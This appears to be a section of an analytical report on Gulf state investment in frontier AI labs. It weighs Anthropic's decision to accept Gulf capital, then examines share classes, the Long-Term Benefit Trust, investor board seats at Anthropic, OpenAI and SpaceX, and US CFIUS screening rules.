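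The table goes further than Amodei did, because a lab with these payoffs would take the money even if its rival refused. To represent a reluctant lab, which accepts only after others have, the model needs a penalty for accepting alone, such as damage to the lab's reputation. If that penalty is 2 points, the lone accepter's payoff falls from +1 to −1, and A does best by matching B's choice. Neither lab would then gain by breaking a mutual promise to refuse, so a voluntary agreement could work without a government ban.

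Anthropic's behavior fits this second version. Gulf funds had invested in both of its rivals by the end of 2024, but Anthropic didn't raise money from a Gulf state until September 2025. The delay could also mean that Anthropic didn't need the money earlier.

Once B has accepted, A should accept only if the edge it would lose by refusing is larger than the extra harm its own acceptance would do. In the table, the edge is worth 2 and the extra harm is 1, so A should accept. If the edge were worth only 0.5, A would end up with −1.5 by refusing and −2 by accepting, so it should refuse regardless of what B does. The fact that others are already taking the money is therefore not enough to justify taking it.

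Amodei's conclusion follows only if the money matters, and Anthropic's later fundraising casts some doubt on that. In February 2026 MGX was in talks to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars to Anthropic's round, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). The round closed at $30 billion, so if MGX's final contribution was below $1 billion, it supplied less than a thirtieth of the money. Anthropic raised $108 billion in its three private rounds from September 2025 to May 2026. MGX's total spending on Anthropic shares, estimated above at about $6.6 billion, would be 6% of that even if all of it had gone into those rounds. Qatar's contributions would increase the Gulf share, but their size isn't public.

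Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how eager other investors would be, so it would be unfair to judge the decision only by what happened later. Another large bidder can also help a company even if it supplies little of the money, because competition among investors raises the share price and lets the company sell a smaller stake. Still, the evidence suggests that Anthropic could have stayed at the frontier without Gulf capital, at a somewhat higher cost.

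Amodei's argument also assumes that refusing the money would change little, which looks like a stronger assumption. MGX already owned shares in both rivals, and the Gulf's data centers did not depend on Anthropic's consent. If Anthropic had turned a fund away, the fund might even have put more into OpenAI or xAI. But Anthropic was particularly known for caution, and it was the only prominent frontier lab that had not raised money from Gulf states. Now that it has accepted, any newer lab that wants to refuse will have a harder time convincing its investors that refusal is realistic.

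The remaining assumption is that Anthropic's limits hold. The table treats the choice as a single event, but funding is a series of choices, and each investor can return with a new request. If taking the money today makes a Gulf data center more likely in three years, today's calculation should include the harm from that data center. With his admission about soft power, Amodei conceded that this harm is greater than zero. Whether the hope of future money has changed a lab's conduct is a separate empirical question, but a decision-maker in 2025 had to assign it some probability.

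Both Amodei and his critics also tend to overlook the difference between building large data centers in the Gulf, which Anthropic had tried to stop, and selling shares to Gulf investors, which it decided to do. On a narrow reading, Anthropic had not adopted the practice it campaigned against and hardly needed the "everyone else is doing it" defense. Amodei offered that defense anyway, which suggests that he saw the two as steps in the same direction.

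### Enriching rulers

Some of the money Anthropic makes for its shareholders now belongs to a government that imprisons dissidents. MGX's $20 billion paper gain is the clearest example. The state also gained some standing. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX's success came as a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies.

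The weight this objection deserves depends on whether it concerns consequences or complicity. If it concerns consequences, the gain is modest relative to Abu Dhabi's existing wealth. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and ADQ hold roughly $1.65 trillion in total, so a $20 billion gain adds about 1.2%, and some of that gain belongs to outside investors in MGX's fund. MGX would also have earned something by investing elsewhere. It is hard to name an act of repression that the UAE could afford only because of its gains from Anthropic.

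Much of the gain may come from an earlier purchase rather than the 2025 decision. ATIC bought 2.7% of Anthropic from FTX when the company was worth $18.4 billion. If later share issues cut that percentage by two-thirds, the stake would still have been worth about $14 billion at the listing price. Two-thirds is a cautious assumption, since the rounds from September 2025 onward and the listing together cut existing holdings by only about a quarter. If Mubadala kept those shares or passed them to MGX, Abu Dhabi would have made billions of dollars on Anthropic even if Amodei had never written his message.

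Complicity is different because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A person may refuse to work for a repressive government, even knowing that someone else will take the job, because they believe people are responsible for what they take part in. On this view, Anthropic wronged nobody by failing to stop the FTX sale, but it did something worse when it sought out the same kind of shareholder. Amodei's reply about running a business answers the very strict principle that no bad person may ever benefit, which few critics hold. A more reasonable principle is that a company shouldn't seek a partnership with a repressive government when it has other sources of money. The memo's argument against that principle again depends on how badly Anthropic needed the capital.

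Most large companies have shareholders they disapprove of, and Gulf funds own shares in many of these companies. This is a fair point in Anthropic's defense, but it is weaker for a company that presents itself as a safeguard against authoritarian uses of its own product.

### Credibility and the case against authoritarian AI

Critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy as soon as the message leaked. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called the plan a "major reversal" of the company's refusal of Saudi money and a sign that AI companies were abandoning their ethics for funding. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, since Anthropic was now approaching the UAE and Qatar and had never objected to Abu Dhabi's purchase. The plan instead reversed Anthropic's practice of raising its own capital without Gulf governments.

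A more precise version of the charge followed in 2026. On May 14 Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper about AI competition between the United States and China. In it, Anthropic says that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party" and warns that governments will soon be able to use AI to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale. MGX joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round later that month.

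In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, published by the investigative news site The Intercept, Biddle (2026) wrote that Anthropic's paper condemns China's use of AI for censorship, surveillance and the repression of dissidents but leaves out that an authoritarian monarchy owns a stake in the company. He took this as evidence that Anthropic has a double standard and is as "calculating and ethically flexible" as its competitors. He conceded that the stake was probably small. Anthropic declined to comment.

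The omission has an innocent explanation, because a paper about the United States and China has no obvious place for a paragraph on Abu Dhabi. The shareholding doesn't contradict the paper's main recommendation either. The paper is about which countries lead in developing AI, and an investor's stake of about 2% in an American company does not make the UAE a leader. But the paper argues that it matters who leads because autocrats could use AI against their own citizens. That concern also applies to the UAE, whose surveillance record resembles the one the paper condemns, on a smaller scale. Readers can reasonably ask whether Anthropic objects to authoritarian government or to China, and the company's silence about its own investor makes it harder to tell.

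In other writing, quoted by the newsletter Platformer, Amodei argued that today's autocracies depend on people to carry out orders, and that people sometimes refuse. "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits," he wrote. If that is the danger, who owns a few percent of the shares matters less than who gets the models, chips and data centers, and Amodei drew the line at that access in 2025. Defenders of the decision can cite this as evidence that his thinking has been consistent.

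In practice, Gulf investment weakens Anthropic's lobbying. When the company argues for tighter controls on chip exports, opponents can bring up its shareholders instead of answering the argument. The argument may be just as good as before, but officials give weight to a company's testimony partly because they believe it would make sacrifices for its position. Anthropic has some evidence that it would. In early 2026 it refused demands from the US Department of Defense that conflicted with its limits on uses such as mass surveillance. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, praised the company for trying to define what it will and won't do. In September 2026, Al-Monitor reported Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude for missile and influence projects in the UAE, Iran and Yemen, so the company was still willing to publish awkward information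 about an investor's country.

These cases show that Anthropic can refuse a powerful customer and embarrass a region where it has investors. But neither involved a request from a Gulf shareholder or required Anthropic to give up the next round of Gulf money.

### Whether one exception leads to the next

Critics of the memo can also object that each exception weakens the next refusal. Anthropic tolerated an Abu Dhabi shareholder in 2024, raised money from Qatar in 2025, and named MGX a co-lead in 2026. No single step was large, but an investor who watches this sequence learns that Anthropic's limits can move when the investor offers enough money, and may reasonably try to move them again.

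The worry is more serious because the memo's logic also applies to data centers. If rivals gain from cheap Gulf electricity and quick construction, Anthropic will again be at a disadvantage, and it could again say that it tried to prevent the race and failed. In the two-lab model, the edge from a Gulf data center might be much larger than the edge from Gulf money. Anthropic can consistently accept the money and refuse the data center only if the data center's extra harm outweighs its extra advantage. Amodei believes it does, for the supply chain reasons he gave. This position is defensible, but it depends on two quantities that can change, and a company under pressure has an incentive to revise its estimates of both.

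A defender can answer that a rule against taking any Gulf money is also risky. If Anthropic had followed one and then run short, it might have had to accept much worse terms from the same investors. Taking a limited amount early, while it had other options, left it better able to say no. This argument is plausible for a company in Anthropic's situation after 2025, with investors competing to invest, but much less so for a lab that depended on a Gulf fund to close its round.

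### How OpenAI and xAI justified the same choice

OpenAI took Gulf money earlier and has given a more positive reason for working with Gulf governments. When it launched a program of partnerships with governments in May 2025, it argued that countries building on American AI would have an alternative to authoritarian versions of the technology. If each Gulf partnership does good, the harm in the table becomes a benefit, and there is no dilemma and no reason to want a ban. OpenAI can therefore treat a data center in Abu Dhabi, the main thing Amodei wants to prevent, as an achievement.

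OpenAI's argument is strongest on the worry that Gulf states would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. It is weaker on what the Gulf governments themselves might do with the technology, since buying from an American supplier doesn't make a government democratic. OpenAI also combines the two kinds of relationship that Amodei wanted to keep apart. According to Al-Monitor, its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed energy and government deals in the UAE in November 2026 while the company was seeking Gulf funding.

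xAI seems never to have made a case at all. When it announced its December 2024 round, it said that the money would pay for infrastructure, products and research. Anthropic attracted more criticism than either rival partly because it had stated a standard against which people could measure it, and a lab that never states one avoids the charge of hypocrisy without behaving any better.

### The record since the memo

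Anthropic soon carried out the first part of the plan, announcing the Qatar Investment Authority's first investment six weeks after the message. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described this as opening Anthropic to Middle Eastern sovereign wealth, a source of capital the company had previously ignored. Qatar invested again in both 2026 private rounds, including the $65 billion round in May, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Anthropic also accepted money from MGX.

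No Saudi state investor is known to have bought shares from Anthropic, so the company appears to have kept to its 2024 refusal. That refusal has had less effect since November 2026, because Anthropic can't stop a Saudi fund from buying its listed shares on the Nasdaq. It can still decide which investors to approach, and which ones to offer a private sale or a commercial contract.

As of early December 2026, no Gulf data center for Anthropic had been publicly reported. The large projects it is known to have arranged are in the United States. In June it had preliminary agreements to lease more than a dozen American data centers with a combined capacity of over 1 gigawatt (Iraq Sun, *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*). In August it agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on capacity at a West Virginia campus (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's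 Nscale*). That month it also entered a partnership in which Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, will pay for new American data centers that Anthropic will rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). GIC's involvement shows that labs can also find large amounts of state capital outside the Gulf.

This record is consistent with Amodei's promise to hold firm, but it doesn't prove that the promise was ever tested. No public evidence shows that a Gulf investor asked Anthropic for a data center or that Anthropic turned one down. Investors may have asked and been refused, or OpenAI's role in the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus may have already given the emirate what it wanted. Anthropic may also have found enough capacity in the United States. Cloud companies that sell access to Claude could run it in their own Gulf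 facilities, which would be a much smaller step than training new models there.

Building in the Gulf has become more tempting since 2025. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, a September 2026 analysis by Jesse Marks for the Arab Gulf States Institute, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. Another poll found that local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. Grid connections and large transformers are also in short supply. As a result, American technology companies are exploring sites abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE are offering them. If American sites become scarce, refusing a Gulf data center will be much harder for Anthropic than it was when Amodei wrote his message.

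## Reading the votes, board seats and information rights

The rights attached to the shares partly determine whether a Gulf investment is "purely financial," as Amodei put it in his memo. With the same 2% stake in a lab, MGX could have only a claim on its profits or could also attend every board meeting. Anthropic's arrangements are fairly easy to read in its stock market filing, while OpenAI's agreements with its investors are mostly private.

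### The rights an investor can obtain

| Right | What the investor can do with it | What usually happens at a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Help elect directors and decide on mergers and changes to the charter | Continue, though the company may change the number of votes per share |
| Board seat | Choose a director, who votes on the chief executive, budgets and large deals | The right to choose ends, but the director may stay |
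| Board observer | Send someone to hear discussions and read board papers, without a vote | Ends |
| Information rights | Receive regular accounts and budgets, and sometimes question managers | End, and public reports replace them |
| Veto over listed decisions | Block specific steps, such as a sale of the company or heavy borrowing | Ends |
| Pro rata right | Buy enough of each new issue to keep the same percentage | Ends |
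| Registration right | Make the company do the paperwork for a public sale of the investor's shares | Continues for some years |

Most of these rights come from preferred shares, which private investors usually buy and which are paid out before ordinary shares if the company is sold or fails. The company's charter, its founding legal document, sets out preferred shareholders' votes and vetoes. Separate agreements cover information and board seats. When the company lists on a stock exchange, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones and most of the agreements expire. US securities rules also stop a listed company from giving important news to favored shareholders before telling the market, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential.

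A director and an observer may read the same board papers, but a director owes legal duties to the company, regardless of who nominated the director. An observer usually owes only what a contract specifies, and the company can ask an observer to leave when the board discusses legal advice or a conflict of interest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, obtained an observer seat in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

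Information rights normally cover finances, so an investor would see from a lab's budget how much compute it plans to buy but would not receive the model or the research code. Budgets from competing labs are valuable to anyone who can compare them, and MGX has invested in OpenAI and two of its competitors. Sam Altman said in a court declaration that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. MGX bought shares in xAI and Anthropic after its first investment in OpenAI. It isn't public whether MGX ever had that access or, if so, whether OpenAI ended it.

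Vetoes can be even harder to see from outside. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director whom preferred shareholders elected. The list of those decisions was in a private agreement.

Investors can also attach conditions to their money. The investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round, including MGX, reportedly could recover or renegotiate their investment if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The $40 billion round of 2025 could have shrunk to $20 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of that year. OpenAI finished it in October 2025. The company had many other reasons to restructure, but these conditions let investors put financial pressure on a decision about who controls OpenAI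 without needing votes.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic has five kinds of common stock, two of which have only one share each. Anthropic calls this a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" on the first page of its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
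| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers nearly everything shareholders decide, including three of the seven board seats. The founders' Class F share of 50.1% is enough to win it alone. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%, and they would keep it even if they gave away nearly all their other shares.

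The founders' control has two limits. If most of them can't agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A shareholders. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. After that, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An investor would then need several years of elections to replace the whole board.

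The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors through its Class T share. Zinner notes that filling one of those seats requires an additional approval. The trust has room for five trustees and had four in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. They receive a salary but no Anthropic shares, so they don't profit from a higher valuation.

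Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can give advice and choose directors, who supervise the managers. If Anthropic's managers wanted to grant a Gulf investor something, the trustees could object, but they would have to act through the board.

Gulf investors may have lost a little power in the listing, which ended the board seat reserved for investors. Before it, the holders of voting preferred shares together elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, as loops explains. A Gulf fund with those shares therefore had a small say in the choice. The ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the trust elected the rest. The general vote now decides all three seats outside the trust's control, and the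 founders can win that vote alone.

### Which class the Gulf investors hold

MGX holds at least some Class A shares, because it bought stock in the public offering and Anthropic sold only Class A there. The class of MGX's earlier shares is not public, nor is the class of any shares the Qatar Investment Authority holds. Both sets of shares are probably mostly Class A, because Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners," which fits cloud companies and chipmakers better than investment funds. But "primarily" allows exceptions, and Anthropic had non-voting preferred shares before the listing.

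The shares Mubadala's subsidiary bought from FTX are the most likely exception, since they reportedly carried no votes. They may have become Class N shares at the listing. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so selling them on the open market would then give them votes. A transfer to MGX might not, because Mubadala is one of MGX's founding partners and the two could count as affiliates.

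Under the same rule, a Gulf fund that bought Amazon's or Google's shares would receive voting stock, even though the seller never had a vote. A lab that uses non-voting shares to limit a particular investor's influence therefore has to consider what happens when that investor, or another holder, sells them.

The quarterly reports due in February 2027 may help, because investment managers must also state how many shares they hold with sole, shared or no voting authority. A fund could hold Class N shares without reporting them, because that class isn't listed. If MGX reported far fewer Class A shares than the 206 million implied by its stated gain, that would suggest it also held Class N shares, had sold shares, or held some through another entity.

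No Gulf investor is publicly known to have a seat or an observer on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company filed its investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and the trust agreement with its registration statement, so these are public. But a letter granting extra information to a single small shareholder could stay private, because a company generally has to file only its material contracts and those with certain insiders or named shareholders.

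### How much an MGX vote counts

An investor's share of Anthropic's general vote follows from how much of the Class A stock it owns:

*share of the general vote = 49.9% × (investor's Class A shares ÷ all Class A shares)*

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in Class N shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If we ignore smaller holders of Class N, that leaves 72% of the company for Class A. An investor with 1.1% of the company, all in Class A, owns 1.1 ÷ 72, or 1.5%, of the voting shares. Multiplying that by 49.9% gives about 0.8% of the general vote.

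The 1.1% figure is MGX's minimum on the diluted count, which includes unissued shares that can't vote. On the outstanding shares, its minimum is 1.5% and the central estimate is 2%.

| Share of outstanding stock, all Class A | Share of the general vote | Share if Class F follows Class A or has ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 3.0% | 2.1% | 4.2% |

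These figures are slightly too low because other investors also hold Class N shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million into its own Public Benefit Fund, and the six companies that joined Google in the private sale bought about 193 million. If all these shares count as outstanding, a 2% stake carries about 1.6% of the general vote instead of 1.4%.

As long as a majority of the founders agree, none of this affects the result. An outsider could buy every Class A share, including the founders' own, and still lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. If the founders deadlock, MGX's votes count for about twice as much. At the central estimate of 273 million shares, MGX would own more Class A stock than any single founder, since each had about 240 million shares before the listing. But the seven founders together own at least 17% of Class A, roughly six times as much as MGX.

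MGX's share of the vote would shrink if Class N shares were converted to Class A. For example, if Amazon sold its whole stake to unaffiliated buyers, Class A would grow from 72% of the company to 86.6%, and an investor with 2% of the company would see its share of the general vote fall from 1.4% to about 1.2%. That investor's claim on Anthropic's profits would stay the same.

A small shareholder can also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty if they own 2% of the company or, once it is listed, only $2 million worth of shares. MGX easily meets that requirement. But a court can only enforce the balancing duty, so a shareholder would struggle to win a case over a single business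 decision it disliked.

A large shareholder may also have access to company information without votes. Allocations, a fund administration company, cites court disclosures from early 2025 that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic without votes, a board seat or an observer. Yet Google and Amazon sell Claude to their cloud customers, and Anthropic acknowledges that its arrangements with cloud companies give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms." Finding out whether a Gulf investor had similar access would therefore require checking its commercial contracts as well as its shares.

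### How the trust could lose its power

The trust's board majority protects Anthropic only if nobody can take that majority away. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped design the trust, describes it as a group of experts with growing power to elect the board. The design also included ways for other shareholders to override the trust.

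Anthropic's charter of late 2025 gave stockholders two ways to remove the trust's powers. One required the support of holders of 85% of the voting stock. The other required the support of holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the wording, which excludes non-voting preferred shares from both calculations. The FTX shares would therefore not have counted if they still had no votes. An investor with 2% of the votes could have joined an attempt to remove the trust's powers, but could not have removed them alone. It also could not have blocked the 85% route alone, because that would have taken more than 15% of the votes.

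By September 2026, the charter no longer contained the override. The only way loops found in it to remove the trust's power was to convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one, which required the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any other way had to be in the trust agreement. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. That report is compatible with loops' reading of the charter, since the power could have been in the trust agreement all along.

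The listing changed this again, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees presumably do this through Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they leave for a competitor. The trust agreement should give the exact thresholds and show whether outside investors still have any part in the process.

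If Mowshowitz is right, a Gulf shareholder has little direct say in whether the trust survives, and the founders matter more. They already control the general vote. With enough support from employees, they could also remove the trust, which is the main check on their decisions, including those about investors.

### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still chooses its directors. In the October 2025 restructuring, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received 26% of the company and special rights to appoint every director and replace them at any time. These rights don't depend on the size of its stake, so it could still appoint the whole board after the $122 billion round of March 2026, which would have cut that stake to about 22%.

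Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring. The March round alone would have reduced that to about 23%, still far more than MGX could own. Neither Microsoft nor SoftBank, which has roughly 13%, can use its shares to elect a director. But Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and SoftBank's leverage has come from the money it could provide or withhold.

MGX is therefore buying into a company where even the largest investors have no direct say in who sits on the board. It may still have votes on matters such as a merger, as Delaware law generally provides, and it may have negotiated information rights or a pro rata right. Its repeated purchases are consistent with a pro rata right, but it could have made them without one. MGX has no publicly known board seat or observer at OpenAI, and the rest of its terms are private.

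The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee nonprofits in those states, set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. One condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security questions. An investor that asked OpenAI to release a model early to support the share price would be asking the directors to break that rule. The rule doesn't cover most business decisions, such as where to build a data center, unless they raise a safety or security question.

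It is uncertain whether these terms will survive a stock market listing. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. New investors may want a say in electing directors. If they got one, MGX might gain power without buying more shares.

### SpaceX and Elon Musk

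Gulf investors in xAI now own part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. Before the two companies merged, Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, according to a filing with the US communications regulator. Before its June 2026 listing, SpaceX adopted a structure that preserves this kind of control by giving him supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones.

Supervoting shares often carry ten votes each, so their owner can control a company with a small stake. Suppose one person owns a fraction *x* of the company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. That person has a majority when 10*x* is greater than 1 − *x*, which requires more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. Musk's stake before the merger was more than four times that size.

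Humain owns an estimated 0.25% of SpaceX, which gives it very little voting power. Before the merger, shareholders other than Musk held 58% of the shares but 21% of the votes. At that ratio, Humain's stake would carry about 0.09% of the votes. The exact figure will differ because the merger and the listing changed the share counts, but Musk doesn't need Humain's support to win a vote. The same is true of the Qatari fund, MGX and the other Gulf investors in xAI.

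Suing is also harder for them. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, before they can sue its directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation, a 3% stake would cost about $53 billion, more than MGX's entire first fund.

No Gulf investor is publicly known to have a board seat or a board observer at SpaceX. It isn't public whether any private agreements Gulf investors had with xAI survived the merger. Their other options are to sell their shares, try to persuade Musk, or offer him more money or a commercial deal.

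### Persuading a few people

A skeptic could say that these structures only move the risk. If public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, OpenAI's foundation or Musk, a Gulf government has to win over only the few people in control, and nobody else can easily stop them from agreeing.

This objection has some force, at least at SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone can win every general vote. Gulf investors, including the Qatar Investment Authority and Prince Alwaleed, helped finance his purchase of Twitter in 2022. At OpenAI, an investor would need the support of a majority of the foundation's small board. Nearly all of its members also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so the foundation gave little independent review. One of them, Adebayo Ogunlesi, runs a BlackRock infrastructure firm that invests in data centers alongside MGX. There is no evidence that this has affected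 his decisions at OpenAI, but it shows that a director can have business ties to an investor.

Anthropic's power is spread across more people. Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F vote, which fills three board seats. Three trustees make up a majority of the trust, which fills the other four seats. To change the whole board by persuasion, an outsider would have to win over seven people in two bodies, and the trustees own no shares that would gain value with the next funding round. The two bodies aren't completely separate, though, because the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee.

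An investor with an ordinary request doesn't need to change the board. If MGX wanted a commercial deal, it would need managers who favored the deal and a board majority that did not object. The founders' voting control would make little difference to MGX's chances, because most companies don't put such deals to shareholders.

Another problem with the objection is that investors can influence a company's leaders through offers as well as threats. In a company with one vote per share, a 2% shareholder can threaten to join a campaign against the chief executive, and in a close election 2% may decide the result. Founders with 50.1% of the votes can ignore that threat, but they can't ignore an offer of several billion dollars if they need the money. Their voting control also prevents other shareholders from replacing them if they accept bad terms.

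Control by founders or a foundation reduces only the power an investor gets from votes. How well it keeps the hope of future money from swaying a lab depends on the character of the people in charge, how badly they need capital, and whether anyone independent can refuse on the company's behalf. Anthropic has the strongest safeguard of this last kind, since its trustees choose most of the board, and SpaceX has the weakest.

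### Where Gulf investors did get seats

Gulf state investors sometimes take more than a passive stake. In June 2016 Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund put $3.5 billion into the ride-hailing company Uber at a valuation of $62.5 billion. It received a little over 5% of the company and a board seat for its managing director, Yasir Al-Rumayyan.

The seat gave the Saudi state's fund a vote on Uber's leadership and regular access to the company's plans, but not control. When investors forced out Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in 2017, American venture capital firms led the effort, and the Saudi fund was not among those demanding his resignation.

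It is harder to judge whether the Saudi investment affected what Uber said in public. In a 2019 interview Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the killing of Jamal Khashoggi a serious mistake and compared it to a fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. He also praised Al-Rumayyan as a constructive board member. He soon withdrew the comparison and condemned the killing. His interview remarks could reflect loyalty to a colleague, caution toward a major shareholder or a poor answer, so they are weak evidence that the seat changed Uber's conduct.

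Al-Rumayyan kept his seat on Uber's board after the company went public in 2019, when an investor's contractual right to choose a director would normally end. Another official of the Saudi fund, Turqi Alnowaiser, replaced him in 2023. A board that values an investor's representative can keep nominating one, and shareholders usually elect the board's nominees.

MGX got its own board seat in January 2026, when TikTok's American business moved into a new joint venture. MGX, the software company Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake each took 15%, and David Scott, MGX's chief strategy and safety officer, became one of seven directors. The venture is responsible for American users' data, the security of the recommendation algorithm and content moderation, so an executive of an Emirati state investor helps oversee a service that influences what Americans see. Most of the directors are American,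 and Scott can't decide anything alone.

MGX has a board seat at TikTok but none at Anthropic. At the TikTok joint venture's reported value of about $14 billion, MGX's 15% stake was worth $2.1 billion, a third of what it has probably spent on Anthropic. The percentage owned matters more than the amount invested, because 15% of a company corresponds roughly to one board seat in seven, while 2% is too little for a seat. Bargaining power matters too. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had to give up control of the American business or face a ban, and Uber was losing money in a global price war, whereas Anthropic could choose among many willing investors by 2026.

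Anthropic could still offer MGX a seat. The founders can elect three directors with their own votes, and no other shareholder could stop them from giving one of those seats to an MGX executive. The four directors elected by the trust could outvote the MGX director, who would still receive the board's papers. The most serious obstacle would be the US government, which can review a foreign investor's board seat even when the investor's stake is very small.

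## Screening the investment under US law

If Anthropic gave MGX a board seat or an observer seat, the US government could review the investment, attach conditions to it or order MGX to sell. Without such rights, MGX can probably keep buying Anthropic shares without seeking US government approval. The difference comes from the rules of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign investments for national security risk. The Treasury chairs the committee, and its eight other permanent members include the Departments of Defense, Justice and Commerce.

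CFIUS has jurisdiction over only certain kinds of transaction. A lab's lawyers therefore have to establish whether the investor is foreign, whether the lab is a sensitive business, whether the deal gives the investor control, and, if it doesn't, whether it gives the investor certain other rights.

### The four tests

Any foreign government, citizen or company counts as a foreign investor, and so does an American company that one of them controls. MGX, Mubadala, Humain and the Gulf sovereign wealth funds all count, as does Kingdom Holding, a private investor. MGX would still count if it invested through a Delaware subsidiary. The rules exempt some investors from a few close allies, such as Canada and the United Kingdom, but no Gulf state has been on that list.

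The second test is whether the lab is a "TID U.S. business" (TID stands for technology, infrastructure and data). A company qualifies if it develops critical technologies. eCFR's *Critical technologies*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines these by reference to export control lists. SpaceX clearly qualifies, because rockets are on the US Munitions List. It is less clear whether AI models count. CFIUS names AI among its key sectors of focus, but that isn't a legal definition. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the most powerful closed models to its control list, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

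A company can also qualify as a TID business by holding sensitive personal data, such as health or financial records, usually on more than one million people. FindLaw reproduces an official example in which a credit reporting agency meets this test. A lab whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom discuss their health with it, would likely meet it too, so all three labs are probably TID businesses, whatever the status of their models.

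Control means the power to decide important matters at a company, through votes, board seats, a contract or some other arrangement. No fixed percentage establishes it, but a solely passive investment of 10% or less does not count as control. Every known Gulf stake in a frontier lab is well below 10%.

Until 2018, that would have ended the inquiry. A law passed that year extended CFIUS's authority to some investments that don't give control, and the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put it into effect. According to the text in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, CFIUS can review a stake of any size in a TID business if the deal gives the investor one of these:

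- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat or an observer on the board, or the right to nominate a director
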